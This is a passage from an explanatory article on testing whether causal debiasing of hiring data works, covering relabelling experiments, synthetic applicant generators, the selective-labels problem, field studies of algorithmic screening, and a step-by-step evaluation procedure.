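Equalising seems to have overcorrected when the classifier is judged by the original labels, favouring older applicants, but the corrected labels show that it still favours younger ones. With a neural network, this hidden disparity was 0.095, or roughly 10 percentage points. Training the random forest on corrected labels instead of equalised data reduced the disparity from 0.042 to 0.017 and lowered its ranking score (AUC) by about one point.

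More discrimination in the data made the original labels more misleading. When Sariola and colleagues doubled the employers' bias, the equalised random forest had a disparity of −0.038 by the original labels and 0.133 by the corrected ones. They also resampled the data to imitate ordinary hiring records, so that 90% of the younger applicants but only 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. The neural network then had a disparity of −0.11 by the original labels and 0.27 by the corrected ones.

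The 60% reduction is less impressive than it sounds because the same procedure corrected both the training and test labels. A model trained on the corrected labels should therefore do well on the test even if the corrections are wrong. The classifiers also predicted callbacks poorly, with ranking scores of 0.58 and 0.59 (guessing gives 0.5), so the estimates for individual applicants are probably rough.

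With correspondence data, an analyst can do a simpler check without labels by comparing the shares of younger and older applicants that the classifier selects.

#### From age to sex and race

The experiment tested only age, so its numbers don't apply to sex or race. The same mechanism applies to both, though, because any prejudice in the labels makes some of a classifier's unfair choices look correct. Changing a name is simpler than changing an age, since a 65-year-old would normally have a longer work history than a 30-year-old.

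The relabelling algorithm could leave sex bias uncorrected, however. Kline and colleagues found that some companies favour men and others favour women. These biases can cancel in the pooled data, and the algorithm would then stop almost immediately. An analyst would have to correct each company's records separately. This would be less of a problem for race, because the racial gaps in their experiment didn't cancel out.

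The algorithm also isn't suitable for ordinary hiring records. In the worked example, it would keep changing labels until it had removed the whole 22-point gap, including the 12 points that run through the degree.

### Synthetic applicants with a known bias

An analyst who generates synthetic applicant data knows every path effect in advance and can check whether a method finds them. Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues built a generator for this purpose in *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment* (2025). They interviewed human-resources staff at three Italian companies, drew one causal graph for job offers and another for CVs, and fitted the equations to existing data.

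In the CV graph, gender affects only whether a person wants full-time or part-time work, and the user can adjust the strength of that arrow. At the default setting, 24% of men and 59% of other applicants want part-time work, while 87% of the jobs are full-time. Each applicant's score for a job is

score = 0.8 × education match + 0.5 × experience match + 1.0 × skills match + w × hours match + a small random error

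If w is zero, neither working hours nor gender affects the ranking. If w is positive, men rank higher on average. The difference disappears when the user adjusts the arrow so that about a quarter of each group wants part-time work.

These results follow from the formula, since Iommi and colleagues chose the weights themselves and didn't train a ranking model. The experiment shows that the generator works as intended, but it doesn't show that any correction works. To test a correction, an analyst could set the arrow to a known strength, apply the method, and check whether the effect of gender disappeared while the effects of skills and education stayed the same.

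Even a perfect result would not show that real employers weigh applicants in this way, that the graph is right, or that the chosen applicants would be good at the job. A method also has an unfair advantage if it shares the generator's assumptions, as D-BIAS did when its linear equations were tested on linear data. A harder test would hide a variable from the method, such as the programming talent that made one employer's 15-point preference look like 10 points.

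### Performance is known only for people who were hired

Replacing the employer's decisions with records of job performance may not avoid label bias, because performance reviews can be discriminatory too. Fawkes and colleagues found that 69% of the 14 standard fairness data sets they reviewed used a flawed stand-in for the outcome of interest. Employers also have reviews only for the people they hired, which researchers call the selective-labels problem.

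Suppose 60% of the computer scientists in the worked example would do the job well, whatever their gender. The recruiters can partly tell who they are, but demand more of women:

| Computer scientists | Would do well | Hired | Hired and do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 60 | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| 300 men | 180 | 150 | 120 (80%) |

A model trained on the people hired would predict that 90% of female computer scientists and 80% of male ones will do well. Both figures are far too high, and the difference between men and women comes entirely from the recruiters' higher bar for women. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes don't guarantee fairness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much an analyst can learn about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when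 some outcomes are missing.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, faced this problem with applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They wanted to know whether algorithms would choose better people to interview, but they could see only what happened to those whom recruiters had interviewed. They tried three ways round it:

- They looked only at people who had been interviewed and checked whether those with high algorithmic scores were hired more often.
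- They gave more weight to interviewed people who resembled those the recruiters usually rejected. If similar applicants had a one-in-five chance of an interview, each one interviewed stood for five. This works only if recruiters didn't rely on anything missing from the data.
- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were more lenient. Lenient recruiters interview some people whom strict ones would reject, which reveals how such borderline applicants do.

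All three favoured the algorithms over the recruiters. The table gives the estimates from the weighting method and the share of Black and Hispanic people among those selected for interviews.

| Who selects | Later hired | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The standard algorithm picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm gives extra credit to applicants whose chances are hard to predict, often because the company has interviewed few people like them, and learns from the results. The applicants they pick are hired at similar rates, but the two algorithms have very different effects on diversity, so good predictions alone don't show that an algorithm is treating groups well.

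The company still decides who is hired, so any prejudice among its interviewers would count as a difference in applicants' quality. Li and colleagues had data on performance ratings and promotions for only a small group of employees. Their algorithms' scores were more positively related to both measures than the scores of a model that imitated recruiters, but Li and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

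### Evidence from real hiring

The best evidence on job performance comes from *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020). A large company had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm's decisions overrode those of the human screeners for randomly selected applicants. Interviewers didn't know whether the algorithm or a human screener had chosen each candidate.

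Applicants picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The algorithm also increased hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. Cowgill argues that the algorithm could improve on biased screeners because they sometimes interviewed people they would usually reject, which gave it evidence about such applicants. It would not have this evidence if an employer's prejudice were consistent enough to reject them every time.

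He also found that the algorithm's weights were a poor guide to its effects. The algorithm could penalise inexperienced applicants and still help them if the screeners penalised them more. An employer should therefore compare a corrected model with the process it would replace, as well as with a fair ideal.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. Those outcomes are not the same as job performance, since other employers' prejudices also affect who gets a job.

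However, the interviews themselves worked against diversity. Requiring applicants to record answers without a live interviewer cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete the recording. A check that began with the completed interviews would miss the women who had already left. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) had a similar dropout problem. When recruiters could see reports from AI interviews, 46% of the candidates they shortlisted passed the final interview, compared with 29% when they could not. But three-quarters of the applicants had never completed the AI interview, and the study has no data on performance after hiring.

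An employer should count final hires as well as places on the shortlist. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) used nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology companies to simulate shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. These shortlists sometimes made little difference to who got the job. If most applicants are men, balancing the list means adding women with lower algorithmic scores. A manager who judges people the same way as the algorithm will then reject those women, even without being biased against women.

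A test of whether debiasing worked should also check each job separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US standards. Pooling all the positions could hide that impact.

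None of these studies tested a model trained on causally edited data, so they don't show how such a model would affect diversity or performance.

### An evaluation procedure

The steps below compare two corrections of the worked example. The first cuts only Gender → Hired, and the second also cuts Gender → Major. In both cases, the employer trains a model without the gender column.

1. **Set the targets before editing.** Cutting the direct arrow should reduce the direct effect from 10 points to zero and keep the 12 points that run through the degree. Cutting both should reduce both effects to zero.
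2. **Recalculate the path effects in the corrected records.** Both edits meet their targets. If several causal graphs are plausible, repeat this step for each.
3. **Score real applicants whom you left out of the training data, without editing their features.** Both edits produce the same model, which scores real men 12 points higher on average, so the direct edit has met its target and the double edit has not.
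4. **Apply the actual hiring rule.** If the employer fills its 270 places with the highest scorers, the gap is 27 points for both edits.
5. **Change one feature at a time.** Changing the name has no effect on the score, and adding a computer science degree raises it by 30 points. With a language model, score unchanged résumés repeatedly first, as Ul Haq and colleagues did seven times, to see how much the scores vary by themselves.
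6. **Measure ability in a random sample of all applicants**, including those the model would reject. One way is a work test that examiners mark without seeing names.
7. **Follow the results through to final hires and job performance**, for each job and for combinations of sex and race.

An employer that looked only at the training records would prefer to cut both arrows, even though it would then hire from the same 400 computer scientists as it would with no edit.

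The worked example has no data on job performance, so the employer would have to collect some. Suppose it gives a work test to 400 applicants chosen at random, and 60% of the computer scientists pass, compared with 40% of the others. The degree then predicts a 20-point advantage, with a standard error of about 5. The model's 30-point premium would look too high, although it accurately reflects how much the employer used to reward the degree. Reducing the premium to 20 would narrow the gap in real applicants' average scores from 12 points to 8. But the top 270 would still all be computer scientists, so the employer would also have to change how it fills the places, for example by using the test results to choose among them.
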